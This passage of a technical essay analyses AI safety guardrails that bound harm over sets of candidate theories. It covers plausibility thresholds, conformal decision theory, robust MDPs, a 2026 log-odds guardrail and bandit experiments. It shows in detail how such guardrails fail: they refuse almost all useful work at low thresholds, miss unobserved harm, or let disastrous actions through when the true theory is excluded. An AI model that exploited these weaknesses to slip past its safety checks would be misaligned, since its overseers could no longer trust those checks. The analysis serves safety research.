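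The plausibility threshold has the same weakness, because it applies to one theory at a time. Suppose someone divides theory 3 into ten variants that differ in some irrelevant detail, each with a posterior of 0.00099 and the same 0.3 probability of harm. Theory 3 passed the threshold of α = 0.005 as a whole, but none of its variants do, so the cautious bound drops from 0.3 to 0.02 with no new evidence. Designers can restore the guarantee by lowering α tenfold to match the variants' smaller priors, but this also admits other theories that were below the old threshold. The posterior average stays at about 0.006 however finely anyone divides the theories.

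## The view that caution should be calibrated

All of these rules depend on a number that designers have to choose with little evidence, such as a plausibility threshold or a probability too small to matter. Designers could instead calibrate caution to something they can measure, starting with how often the system does harm.

### Adjusting caution after each outcome

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that becomes more cautious after each harm and slightly less cautious after each safe step. The method grew out of conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a predictor's margin of error until the predictions are right at a chosen rate. The new method applies the same idea directly to decisions.

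A single number, the caution setting, controls how careful each decision is. After a decision, the system observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 (full harm) and updates the setting:

new setting = old setting + step size × (loss − target rate).

With a step size of 0.1 and a target rate of 0.01, one full harm raises the setting by 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. A safe step lowers it by 0.001, so it takes 99 safe steps to undo that increase.

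In a guardrail, the setting could control the harm tolerance C. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version in which the system picks the most useful action whose predicted loss is within a moving limit. With the numbers above, each harm would lower C by 0.099 and each safe step would raise it by 0.001. In the opening example with four theories, the cautious bound at α = 0.005 was 0.3, so a guardrail with a tolerance of 0.05 blocked the action. After 250 harmless steps, the tolerance would reach 0.3 and the guardrail would allow the action.

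This helps when a guardrail's estimates are regularly too high, and it works without identifying which theories cause the error. A refused action never produces the evidence that would show it is safe, but the guardrail can still relax because a harmless refusal counts as a safe step. However, the 250 steps may include no evidence about theory 3. If theory 3 is true, the guardrail has relaxed because of unrelated safe steps, and it now allows an action with a 0.3 probability of harm.

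### What the guarantee requires

The method limits the average loss over a long run, even if an opponent chooses the observations to make the system fail. The limit holds even when the true theory isn't among the candidates and the system's predictions are poor. In simulated stock trading, the method kept losses to the chosen limit even when the forecasts were slightly worse than chance, though its returns were worse.

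The proof adds up the changes in the setting. After t steps, the setting has risen by the step size times the total loss minus its allowance, where the allowance is t times the target rate. The total loss can therefore stay far above its allowance only if the setting keeps rising, and it can't keep rising if enough caution prevents harm.

That last clause is the main condition. There must be a safe setting such that, whenever the system is at least that cautious for K steps in a row, its average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. The K steps allow for delay, since a robot may need several steps to get out of someone's way. If the system starts a distance d below the safe setting, then from step K onwards

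average loss over t steps ≤ target rate + (d / step size + K) / t.

With d = 1, K = 1 and the numbers above, the last term is 11/t, so the system can cause at most 21 full harms in its first 1,000 steps and 1,011 in its first 100,000. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) uses the same condition and bound for systems with several agents.

Lekeufack and colleagues warn that a safe setting may not exist, and that showing that one does requires knowledge of the particular field. A guardrail at its most cautious setting refuses everything, so a safe setting exists only if refusing is safe. If running the cooling pump and stopping it are both dangerous, no setting is safe.

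The system must also be able to observe the harm. If the gas detector from the earlier example does miss some leaks, the system records zero loss on those runs, and the guardrail becomes less cautious even though gas escaped.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using one recording of real pedestrians. The robot tried to keep an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. They compared the method with a planner that calibrates its predictions instead of its decisions. That planner draws a region around each pedestrian's predicted path and avoids all the regions.

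| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m |
| Avoids all predicted regions (three step sizes) | 24.7–27.2 s | yes | 0.08–0.80 m |
| Adjusts its caution, smallest step size | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m |
| Adjusts its caution, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | no | 1.12–1.27 m |
| Always very cautious | never arrived | no | 2.27 m |

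The planner that avoided predicted regions was overcautious. A wrong prediction about one distant pedestrian could enlarge the regions until the robot had nowhere to go, and people sometimes walked into it while it stood still. The robot that adjusted its caution ignored errors that didn't affect its route. But with a small step size, it adapted too slowly and hit someone. Even in the safe runs, it came much closer to people than 2 metres, because the 2-metre target applied only to the average.

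The method did best in a simulated factory where a robot picks items off a conveyor belt and is allowed to fail on at most 5 per cent of them. Over 1,000 simulations, the method performed as well as a controller given the best speed in advance. Dropped items are frequent, minor and easy to count, so the robot could learn from them.

### Harms that cannot happen even once

The same rule is a poor defence against an explosion that destroys the plant, because the system becomes more cautious only after a harm, and the explosion would leave no later steps in which to be cautious. If it happened at step 12, the run would end there, and the low average expected over 100,000 steps would never be reached.

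Even with a target rate of zero, the bound still allows 11 harms if the step size and the distance from the safe setting stay the same. To lower the bound to zero, the designers would have to start at a setting they already knew to be safe and never loosen it, in which case the feedback would have no effect.

A long safe record can also make the system take too much risk. After 10,000 safe steps the setting has dropped by 10, and it would take about 101 full harms to bring it back. The guarantee would still hold, because 101 harms in roughly 10,000 steps is about 1 per cent. Designers can prevent such a large drop by giving the setting a minimum, which leaves the guarantee intact as long as the minimum is no more cautious than the safe setting.

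It may help to count near misses. A chemical plant could record a loss whenever a tank gets within ten degrees of its temperature limit, and the system would become more cautious long before an explosion. The pedestrian test similarly measured distance instead of collisions. This works for disasters that give some warning, but a twin theory can predict an explosion the first time anyone tries a new feedstock, with no near misses beforehand.

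Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that learns from recorded or simulated cases before the system is used. It picks the least cautious setting whose average loss on n cases is at most

target rate − (1 − target rate) / n.

The expected loss on the next case is then no higher than the target, if the next case is of the same kind as the others and extra caution never increases the loss. A target of 1 per cent requires at least 99 cases, all of them harmless, and a target of one in a million requires 999,999. The method also requires knowing what would have happened in each case under settings that nobody used, which usually requires a good simulator.

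### Covering only what the decision needs

When feedback would come too late, the guardrail still has to consider the worst case over a set of theories, but a smaller set may be enough. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, studied this for robust Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent's actions move it between states with fixed probabilities. In a robust one, the agent is unsure of these probabilities and judges each policy by the worst case over an *ambiguity set*, which corresponds to the plausible set.

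Designers usually make this set large enough to contain the true probabilities with, say, 95 per cent confidence. The worst case over the set is then at least as bad as the truth with the same confidence. Petrik and Russell show that a robust decision does not require the set to contain the truth with that confidence. A set that contains the truth gives a bound that is valid simultaneously for every policy and every way of valuing the next states, but the agent needs a valid bound only for the policy it will follow.

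The difference can be large. Suppose the harm from an action is a weighted sum of ten uncertain quantities, whose errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large. A round region that contains all ten true values with 95 per cent probability has a worst case about 4.3 standard deviations above the average estimate of harm. A 95 per cent bound on the harm itself needs a margin of only 1.64 standard deviations. The designers accepted one failure in 20, but the region reduces this to about one in 100,000, and the larger margin leads to more refused actions. With 100 uncertain quantities, the region's margin grows to 11.2 standard deviations.

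Applied to a guardrail, this suggests a bound that only requires the set to include some theory predicting at least as much harm from the proposed action as the true theory does. The true theory itself need not be in the set. The designers could choose a small share of the posterior, such as 1 per cent, and use the lowest bound for which the theories predicting more harm hold no more than that share in total. In the opening example, theories 3 and 4 together hold exactly 1 per cent, so the bound is 0.02, whereas the plausible set for a failure probability of 1 per cent gave 0.3. Dividing theory 3 into ten variants doesn't change the new bound, because the rule adds up their weights.

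The lower bound has a weaker guarantee. If theory 3 is true, the bound of 0.02 is wrong, and the designers are relying on theory 3's posterior to estimate how often that happens. Proposition 4.5 does not rely on the posterior in this way, because it holds whichever theory is true, provided α is low enough. The researchers likewise state in the published version of their paper that their method is unsuitable when a guarantee must hold whatever the true probabilities are.

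The gain can also disappear when one guarantee has to cover many actions. In the earlier example with ten actions and ten theories, each theory has a posterior of 0.1 and gives a different action a 0.4 probability of harm. If the designers accept a 10 per cent chance of error for each action separately, the bound for every action is 0.001 and the guardrail allows all ten, although one of those bounds is certain to be wrong. To limit the chance of any error at all to 10 per cent, they could allow 1 per cent for each action, but then every bound goes back to 0.4 and the guardrail blocks everything. Petrik and Russell likewise divide their allowance for error among all the combinations of states and actions.

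### Building and testing the smaller sets

The right set depends on how much future reward the agent expects from each state, and those expectations depend on the set. Petrik and Russell get around this circle by starting with a guess:

1. For each state and action, they draw 1,000 samples from the posterior and find a value that the action's true value is very unlikely to fall below.
2. They build the smallest set, of a fixed shape, whose worst case is no higher than that value.
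3. They solve the decision problem with this set, which gives new expectations of future reward.
4. If the set is also safe for the new expectations, they stop. Otherwise they build a set that works for both the old and the new expectations, and repeat.

The procedure may never finish, so the published version switches to ordinary Bayesian regions after 100 rounds. If it does finish, a theorem shows that the estimated return is too high with probability at most δ. The theorem does not limit how far below the truth the estimate can be, so an agent that always assumed the lowest possible reward would also satisfy it.

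In the simplest test, an action leads to one of five states worth between 1 and 5, and the designers accept an estimate that is too high 5 per cent of the time. Estimates from ordinary Bayesian regions were never too high, so they were more cautious than the designers intended. Estimates from the smaller sets were too high about 5 per cent of the time, as intended, and were closer to the true value. Estimates from the average probabilities were closer still but gave no meaningful protection against overestimates.

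The smaller sets also gave more accurate estimates in two complete decision problems, the standard RiverSwim test and a model of controlling a species' growing population. But the estimates in these problems were never too high, and Petrik and Russell conclude that their method is still too cautious. One likely reason is that it takes the worst case separately for each state and action, as if everything could go wrong at once.

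The shape of the sets also matters. The usual sets limit the total error in the probabilities and weight errors about unimportant and critical states equally. *High-Confidence Policy Optimization* (Behzadian et al., 2019) derives bounds for sets that weight these errors differently, and uses rough estimates of each state's value to choose the weights.

### Comparing harm with abstaining

An even smaller set of proposals measures only the harm that an action adds. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 for the Scientist AI measures how much an output adds to the harm expected if the system says nothing. It predicts harm twice, once assuming the system releases the output and once assuming it withholds it, and compares the log-odds of the two predictions.

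The *log-odds* of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero when p is 0.5 and negative when p is lower. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds doubles the odds. The guardrail withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, called the trigger. It counts any fall in the log-odds as a rise of zero.

With a trigger of 0.69, four outputs would fare as follows:

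| Probability of harm if withheld | Probability of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.41 | release |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.10 | withhold |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.54 | release |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 2.30 | withhold |

The output in the third row passes even though it adds a tenth to the probability of harm, while the one in the last row fails despite adding less than a hundred-thousandth. The rule is therefore strict about making a rare disaster more likely and lenient when harm is already likely. That suits a guardrail against catastrophes but would be a strange way to treat minor harms that almost never happen.

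The 2026 design uses the posterior average over theories instead of the worst case, so an alarming theory counts only in proportion to its weight. In the opening example, the average probability of harm from releasing the output was about 0.006. If the probability of harm from withholding it is 0.001, release raises the log-odds of harm by about 1.76 and the guardrail withholds the output. If the probability of harm from withholding is 0.004, the increase is only 0.37 and the output passes.

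A very unlikely theory can still lead the guardrail to block an output if the harm is even less likely than the theory. Suppose the probability of harm is one in ten million if the system withholds the output, and a twin theory with a posterior of one in a million predicts certain harm if the system releases it. Releasing the output would then raise the estimated odds of harm elevenfold, so the guardrail withholds it.

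Bengio and colleagues set a floor on the probabilities to avoid infinite log-odds. If the floor is one in a million, the guardrail treats the smaller probability as one in a million, the odds rise by only about 10 per cent, and the output passes. The floor then partly serves as a plausibility threshold, and the designers have to choose its value too.

### What the 2026 design does about overcaution

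The training method is designed to make the predictor match the posterior, so estimates that are too high count as errors, just as low ones do. Bengio and colleagues define a standard called epistemic caution, which applies equally to unjustified confidence that harm will occur and unjustified confidence that it won't. At a level of 0.1, for example, the predictor fails if it gives harm a probability above 0.95 when the posterior gives less than 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior gives more than 0.1. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it is given in use. The standard doesn't cover less extreme mistakes, so a predictor that puts the probability of harm at 0.5 when the posterior puts it at 0.001 does not fail.

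They do not measure how often the guardrail withholds outputs needlessly. For safety-critical uses, they recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large and choosing the trigger conservatively to allow for errors in the estimates, which makes withholding more common. Suppose the designers want no output to double the odds of harm, but the predictor may understate the rise in log-odds by up to 0.5. They would have to lower the trigger from 0.69 to 0.19, and the guardrail would then withhold any output that appeared to raise the odds by about 21 per cent or more. If the error could be as large as 0.69, the trigger would have to be zero, and the guardrail would withhold everything because every rise is at least zero.

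### One output and a whole deployment

The trigger applies to one output at a time. Bengio and colleagues separately limit how much the whole deployment, with its guardrail in place, can raise the log-odds of harm compared with a system that never answers anything. A system can stay below the trigger on every output and still exceed this limit. For example, if 1,000 outputs each raise the log-odds by 0.01 and the effects add up, the total rise is 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2 per cent.

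Their example of a harm that builds up is a mental-health chatbot that makes its users more vulnerable over many replies, each of which the guardrail wrongly accepts as safe. They say nobody can assume the trigger will keep the deployment within its limit. Designers have to check this for the particular harm and system, and establish how the effects of separate outputs combine.

If the effects add up, the designers could divide the overall limit among the outputs. A limit of 0.69 over 1,000 outputs leaves 0.00069 for each, so the guardrail would withhold any output that raised the odds by 0.07 per cent or more. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a risk budget that the system tracks as it goes. This would waste less of the limit on harmless outputs, but one risky answer early on could use up most of it and leave the system unable to answer later questions.

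Bengio and colleagues' main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that would exceed the overall limit even with the guardrail in place. Lowering the limit usually makes more predictors count as dangerous, which can weaken the bound. They describe this trade-off but do not resolve it.

### When abstaining is dangerous

The design still needs a safe fallback because it assumes that withholding an output is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues state that the trigger needs a separate analysis when withholding an output carries its own risk.

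When the fallback is dangerous, the log-odds rule can permit a harmful change and fail to bring about a helpful one. Suppose a hospital patient's current treatment has a 0.3 probability of causing serious harm. A change that raises this to 0.4 increases the log-odds by only 0.44, which is below a trigger of 0.69, so the guardrail permits it even though it makes the patient worse off. The guardrail also permits a change that lowers the probability to 0.05, but it can't make the system propose that change. If the system proposes it too late or not at all, the patient stays on the dangerous treatment and the guardrail records no excess risk.

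## Can anyone know how low the threshold must be?

If a catastrophe comes without warning, designers have nothing to calibrate the threshold α against. The guarantee in Proposition 4.5 would still protect them, but only if α is below the failure probability δ times the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows that prior.

### What a 100-bit theory requires

Under the simplicity prior, a theory of 100 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If δ is 0.01, α must then be below about 10⁻³². A hundred bits is only enough to store about a dozen typed characters, and a realistic model of a chemical plant would need far more.

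| Length of the true theory | Its prior | α must be below | Clean runs that remove a false theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 27 |
| 100 bits | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³² | 108 |
| 1,000 bits | 10⁻³⁰¹ | 10⁻³⁰³ | 1,021 |
| 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸ | 10⁻²⁴¹⁰ | 8,124 |

The last column uses the earlier false theory, in which every second run overheats, and gives it the same prior as the true theory. The wait grows only in proportion to the length, so someone who expects evidence to remove the false alarms can accept an α of 10⁻³² without much worry.

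However, ordinary runs never remove twin theories. Once the true theory has gained a substantial posterior, an α of 10⁻³² admits twins whose false alarms take about 100 bits to write. The disagreement over α is therefore largely about whether false alarms that routine data can refute matter more than those about things nobody has tried.

### The figure depends on the language

The length of a theory depends on the programming language used to express it. A language with built-in chemistry might express a theory in 100 bits, while one without it might need 400. With δ at 0.01, switching from the first language to the second lowers the required α from about 10⁻³² to about 10⁻¹²².

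By the invariance theorem, the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points out, a constant added to the length becomes a constant factor in the weight. Even a 300-bit translator, which would be remarkably short, can change the weight by a factor of 10⁹⁰.

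The choice of language matters little for pure prediction in the long run. Leike and Hutter note that when a simplicity prior is used to predict a computable sequence with no randomness, changing the language changes the total number of errors only by a constant. *LT^2C^2* (2013) treats the constant as a fundamental problem for short sequences, because any given sequence is the simplest of all in some language.

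More data does not relax the requirement on α, because the requirement refers to the prior. The ratio of a twin's weight to the true theory's also keeps the value the language gave it. If the language has a short instruction that means "disaster from now on", every twin that uses it has extra weight until somebody tries the action in question.

Cohen and colleagues see "no clear desiderata" for choosing a language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* argues that requiring a language to have a short translator on some reference machine only replaces the choice of language with a choice of reference machine.

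### A better proof would not help much

Proposition 4.5 depends on a lower bound on the true theory's posterior, equal to δ times the theory's prior. In Remark B.2, Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the posterior falls almost to this bound, so no higher bound holds in general.

Their case has two theories, and every observation is 0 or 1. The true theory gives the first observation probability δ of being 1, while the rival gives it probability 1. Under both theories, all later observations are fair coin tosses, so only the first observation can distinguish them.

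When δ = 0.01 and the true theory has a prior of 0.001, there is a 1 per cent chance that the first observation is a 1. If it is, the posterior of the true theory drops to 1.001 × 10⁻⁵, just above the floor of 1 × 10⁻⁵, and stays there forever.

Suppose a designer accepts a failure probability of 0.9 per cent. The formula then requires α to be below 9 × 10⁻⁶. If the designer chooses 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the true theory drops out permanently in 1 per cent of runs, which is more than the designer accepted.

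Other cases are less severe. If the true theory has a prior of 0.5, the same bad luck lowers its posterior to 0.0099, about twice the floor. If later observations also distinguished the theories, the true one would return to the set, though the guardrail would have judged some actions without it. The remark also concerns only the posterior, and losing the true theory does no damage if some theory still in the set predicts at least as much harm. A designer who wants a higher α has to assume a condition like these, which Proposition 4.5 does not.

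### Estimating the prior

Cohen and colleagues advise setting α "a few orders of magnitude below" the true model's prior probability, which the programmers must estimate. They say they cannot give general guidance on how to do this, because it depends entirely on the prior in use.

Their theorem limits the failure probability to α divided by the prior of the true model. Suppose designers guess that the true model takes 100 bits and set α a thousand times below 2⁻¹⁰⁰:

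| Actual length of the true model | Limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 95 bits | 0.003% |
| 100 bits | 0.1% |
| 105 bits | 3.2% |
| 110 bits | no guarantee |

An error of ten bits, little more than one typed character, uses up the whole margin. Designers can allow a larger margin by lowering α, but for the imitator, each tenfold cut in α raises the proven limit on the number of questions a thousandfold. For a 100-bit model, two possible actions and the α above, that limit is about 10¹³¹.

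The advice works well when designers can count the candidate models, but few real problems allow a complete list. The travel agency problem had 531,441 possible models, so an even prior gives each a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The α of 10⁻¹⁴ was more than eight orders of magnitude lower, which limits the failure probability to about one in 190 million.

### Starting under supervision

Even if the true theory starts with a small prior, its probability can rise while a mentor makes every decision during an initial period, as Cohen and Hutter proposed for their agent. The guarantee then covers everything after that period and uses the posterior at its end as the new prior. If the true theory's posterior has reached 0.5 by then, an α just under 0.005 is enough for δ = 0.01.

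The true theory can gain weight quickly. If it starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it needs about 100 doublings, which take little more than 100 decisions when each one rules out half the remaining rivals by weight. But progress is negligible if each rival errs at a different step. With 10³⁰ equally weighted rivals and one elimination per step, a million decisions would raise the true theory's weight by only one part in 10²⁴.

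*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests a similar remedy for the dependence on language. Designers can put existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the new data. The combined record is then so long that the choice of language hardly affects the predictions.

Supervision also greatly reduces overcaution. If the true theory has weight 0.5 and α is just under 0.005, the set excludes any twin whose alarm takes more than about seven bits to describe. An α of 10⁻³² would have let in twins with alarms of up to about 100 bits.

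But suppose one of those twins is the true theory, and its alarm takes 20 bits to specify. The mentor never tries the action the alarm is about, so the harmless version of the theory keeps about a million times more weight. If the harmless version has a posterior of 0.5 at the end of the period, the true theory has a posterior of about one in two million. The new α excludes the true theory, so the guardrail may allow the disastrous action. The designers can't detect the mistake because they see only the posteriors.

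A supervised start therefore justifies a higher α only if the designers assume that the true theory is among those the supervised data favour. That assumption is reasonable for a process the mentor has run in all its variations, but much less reasonable for a system meant to do new things.

### Comparing each theory with the best fit

Economists have a test that does not weigh theories by a prior. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) modelled investors who learn about the stock market but distrust their estimates. In the simplest version, each theory is one possible value of the average return. The investor keeps a theory if the probability it gave to the data is at least a set fraction of the highest probability that any theory gave. The investor repeats the test after every observation, so a discarded theory can return.

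This makes the cut-off easier to choose. Epstein and Schneider take it from the significance levels that statisticians use. A 5 per cent level gives a cut-off of about 0.15, and a 2.5 per cent level gives about 0.08.

In their model, an investor who plans only one step ahead buys stocks only if the lowest return still in the set beats the safe interest rate. With their figure of 19 per cent for the yearly variability of returns and a cut-off of 0.15, an investor with 35 years of data requires an estimated advantage of at least 6.3 percentage points a year. Changing the cut-off has a modest and predictable effect. At 0.08, the requirement rises to about 7.2 points.

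In the chemical process, the cut-off of 0.15 removes the theory of frequent overheating after three clean runs, whereas an α of 10⁻³² takes 108. But only the prior counted against a twin, which gives the observed data exactly the same probability as the true theory. The twin therefore passes at any cut-off, however long and contrived its alarm.

The test can also reject the true theory if the list of candidates is too broad. Suppose a process overheats in 10 of 1,000 runs. The true theory, which sets the rate at 1 in 100, gives that exact sequence a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. A program that lists the ten runs in advance gives it a probability of 1, so the true theory fails badly by comparison. Epstein and Schneider's main convergence result avoids this by assuming that the unknown quantity has finitely many possible values, exactly one of which fits best in the long run. The investor's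 beliefs then settle on that value, and the cut-off affects only how quickly they do so. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* uses a different plausibility test, under which the doubt need not disappear.

A 5 per cent level also differs from δ because it limits the chance of rejecting the true value at one particular date, while δ covers the whole run. With N fixed theories, a cut-off of δ/N is enough to cover the whole run, and the rule for α gives the same figure when all N theories have equal priors. For the travel agency and δ = 0.01, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. This cut-off depends on the number of theories instead of the unknown prior.

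A high cut-off can even make a cautious decision maker less cautious than one who averages. Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating*, gives an example with an urn that holds one black ball, one white ball and a third of unknown colour. Drawing a white ball counts as harm. The averaging decision maker starts with even odds on the third ball, so the probability of harm is 0.5. The cautious one considers every possible probability for the third ball and reports the worst case, 0.67.

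Both then see one black ball drawn and returned. With a cut-off of 0.8, the cautious decision maker discards every starting belief that put the chance of a black third ball below 0.6, including the even odds. The cautious decision maker's highest remaining estimate of harm for the next draw is 0.417, which is lower than the averaging decision maker's estimate of 0.444.

In this urn, a cut-off below 0.75 prevents the reversal after one draw. But Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, proves that for every cut-off, some urn and series of draws produce a reversal. A plausible set with a high α has the same fault. In the opening example with four theories, the cautious bound at α = 0.1 was 0.001, below the posterior average of about 0.006.

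### When the true theory is missing

All of these methods choose among candidate theories. If the true theory is not a candidate, its prior is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition. Lowering α only adds theories from the same list. Suppose every candidate describes a tank by its temperature and pressure, and none allows for corrosion. The highest estimate on the list might then be 0.02 when the true probability of a leak is 0.3.

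The forum note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the guarantee is nearly circular, because to know that the list contains the true theory, designers would have to check that the system models the world correctly wherever harm is concerned. For a system with open-ended tasks, that is the original safety problem. The objection is weaker for a narrow system, such as a machine with a few well-understood ways to fail.

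A theory can be nearly correct on ordinary data and still badly understate a rare danger. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent observations the posterior moves towards the candidates whose predictions are closest to the truth. Suppose one run in 6,400 uses a rare feedstock, and half of those runs overheat. An otherwise correct theory that puts their overheating rate at 1 in 100 understates the danger of the feedstock fiftyfold. But its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is only about 0.00025 per run, so it may well be the closest candidate.

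Designers can make the truth more likely to be on the list by making the list longer. Cohen and Hutter suggest including, roughly, every model of the world that a program can approximate, which they consider enough to make the assumption that the truth is on the list harmless. But the prior must then spread over far more theories, so the designer has to accept a much lower α.

Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility of a bound that doesn't need complete theories, but list it as an open problem. People often judge a risky plan by giving a cautious account of what could go wrong, without modelling everything else. A bound that needed only such partial explanations might not require any prior weight on a fully correct model.

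## What experiments show about safety and usefulness

Few experiments have measured how much useful work a low α prevents, and the proofs about the cautious bound do not show it. The most direct test is a small simulation.

### Pessimism at the edge of a cliff

Gaskett's result from 2003 is older than the plausible set. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the test. Gaskett put a learning agent in a simulated world with a cliff, where chance affected the result of each move. The agent used a worst-case method that Heger had introduced in 1994, which updates the value of an action as follows:

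new value = the smaller of the old value and (reward + discounted value of the best next action).

Under this rule, an action's estimated value can fall but never rise, so after one unlucky outcome the agent treats the action as bad forever, however many times it later turns out well. Gaskett found that such extreme pessimism can be "more injurious than beneficial".

Gaskett also tried a compromise that values the next step by a weighted average of the best and worst actions available there. With equal weights, the agent was as pessimistic as before, although it reached the goal in some runs. The formula suggests a reason: moderate pessimism at each step adds up to extreme pessimism over a long path. Suppose the goal is worth 100, a fall is worth −100, and the agent could step off the cliff at any point on its path. A move to the last position before the goal is worth 0, the average of 100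 and −100. A move to the position before that is worth −50, and a move to the one before that is worth −75.

As another remedy, Heger had proposed ignoring very bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen cut-off. The plausibility threshold applies a similar idea to theories.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the effect of α with a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Their bandit has ten options, called arms, each with a random combination of ten yes-or-no features. The agent can see the features but doesn't know which ones raise the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of reward-raising features it has, and each actual reward varies around that average with a variance of one.

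The agent starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, theories about which features give reward, all with the same prior. It updates its posterior after every reward. It picks arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward. An arm whose expected reward is two points higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. High rewards are therefore both what the agent wants and what makes an arm dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this to imitate cases in which a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. They set the limit at the average reward that the best arm can be expected to have, which works out at about 4.1. The risk of a single pull then depends on the arm's average reward:

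| Average reward of the arm | Chance of an explosion per pull |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 81% |

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guardrail at several values of the harm tolerance C. Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls and stopped early if the guardrail rejected every arm. One of the guardrails used the true theory, which no real system could do.

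| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No explosions at small C; frequent explosions at larger C, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Rarely refuses an arm; frequent explosions |
| Plausible set, middling α | Close to the posterior average |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Refuses almost everything; few explosions and little reward, even at larger C |
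| Proposition 3.3 | About as conservative as the plausible set with α near 0 |

Even the guardrail that knew the truth did badly at C = 0.1, because C does not limit the combined risk of 25 pulls.

Raising α, which loosens the guardrail, increased reward at first because the agent could use more arms. At C = 0.1, however, reward began to fall at high α because explosions ended many episodes early, so loosening the guardrail further made the agent both less safe and less useful.

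At intermediate values of α, using the plausible set sometimes led to more explosions and less reward than using the posterior average, and sometimes to fewer explosions and more reward. However, the simulation suits averaging because it draws the true theory at random from the prior, so the weights used in the average are accurate.

### Why a low threshold refused so much

Before the first pull, all 1,024 theories have equal weight. Even the one ranked last has 1/1,024 of the total, so every theory passes the threshold of α = 0.0001. One of them is that all ten features produce reward. Under that theory, a typical arm with five features has an average reward of 5 and an 81 per cent chance of exploding.

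With C = 0.1, the guardrail that uses the plausible set allows only arms with at most two features. In about 57 per cent of episodes no arm has so few, so the episode ends before the first pull. A guardrail that uses the posterior average at the same C allows arms with up to four features, and fewer than 1 per cent of episodes have no such arm. With C = 0.01, the plausible-set guardrail ends about 90 per cent of episodes before the first pull.

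Even when the guardrail permits an arm, the agent may learn little from pulling it. Suppose the only permitted arm has features 3 and 7. Pulling it shows how many of those two features add to the reward but gives no evidence about the other eight. The theory that all eight add to the reward keeps the same weight as its rivals, so, as with the rare feedstock, the guardrail keeps blocking the arms that could refute it.

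The 25-pull episodes are also short for such a low threshold. When two theories differ by one point in an arm's average reward, each pull of that arm raises the log-odds of the true theory over the false one by 0.5 on average. By the earlier formula, a false theory takes about 18 pulls to drop out at α = 0.0001. A failure probability of 1 per cent requires α below 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001, which raises the number of pulls to about 23. The guarantee therefore requires an α in the range where the guardrail refuses almost everything, even with only 1,024 theories and a known prior.

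### How often the bound overestimates harm

In a second test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no refusals and no explosions to end an episode early. Bengio and colleagues recorded how often the cautious bound overestimated the true probability of harm, and compared this with the frequency that Proposition 4.5 guarantees. Since every theory has a prior of 1/1,024, the guaranteed frequency is at least

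1 − α/(1/1,024) = 1 − 1,024 × α.

| α | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 90% |
| 0.0005 | 49% |
| 0.001 or higher | none |

At larger α, the bound overestimated harm far more often than the guarantee requires. A designer might take this as a reason to set α much higher than the proposition allows and so avoid most needless refusals.

But when Bengio and colleagues looked separately at actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, they found that the bound usually underestimated the danger at large α. The high overall rate at which the bound held came from less dangerous actions.

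At α = 1 the plausible set contains one theory. All theories are tied before the first pull, so suppose the guardrail picks one at random. If only one of an arm's five features yields a reward, the chosen theory will predict at least the true reward, and so at least the true danger, 97 per cent of the time. If four of them do, that falls to 19 per cent. The guardrail's estimates tend towards the middle, which is too high for safe arms and too low for dangerous ones.

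Suppose that 90 per cent of actions are fairly safe, and that the guardrail overestimates the risk of all of these but of only a fifth of the dangerous ones. It then overestimates the risk of 92 per cent of all actions, but underestimates the risk of four out of five dangerous ones. To judge whether a higher α is acceptable, designers need the error rate for dangerous actions alone.

### What the bandit leaves out

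In a forum post, one of Bengio's co-authors called their paper "basically maths plus some toy experiments". The simulation gives the guardrail almost every advantage disputed in the earlier objections. The true theory is always among the candidates, its prior is known, and the computer calculates the posterior exactly. The agent sees every reward, so no harm goes unrecorded, and refusing every arm is always safe.

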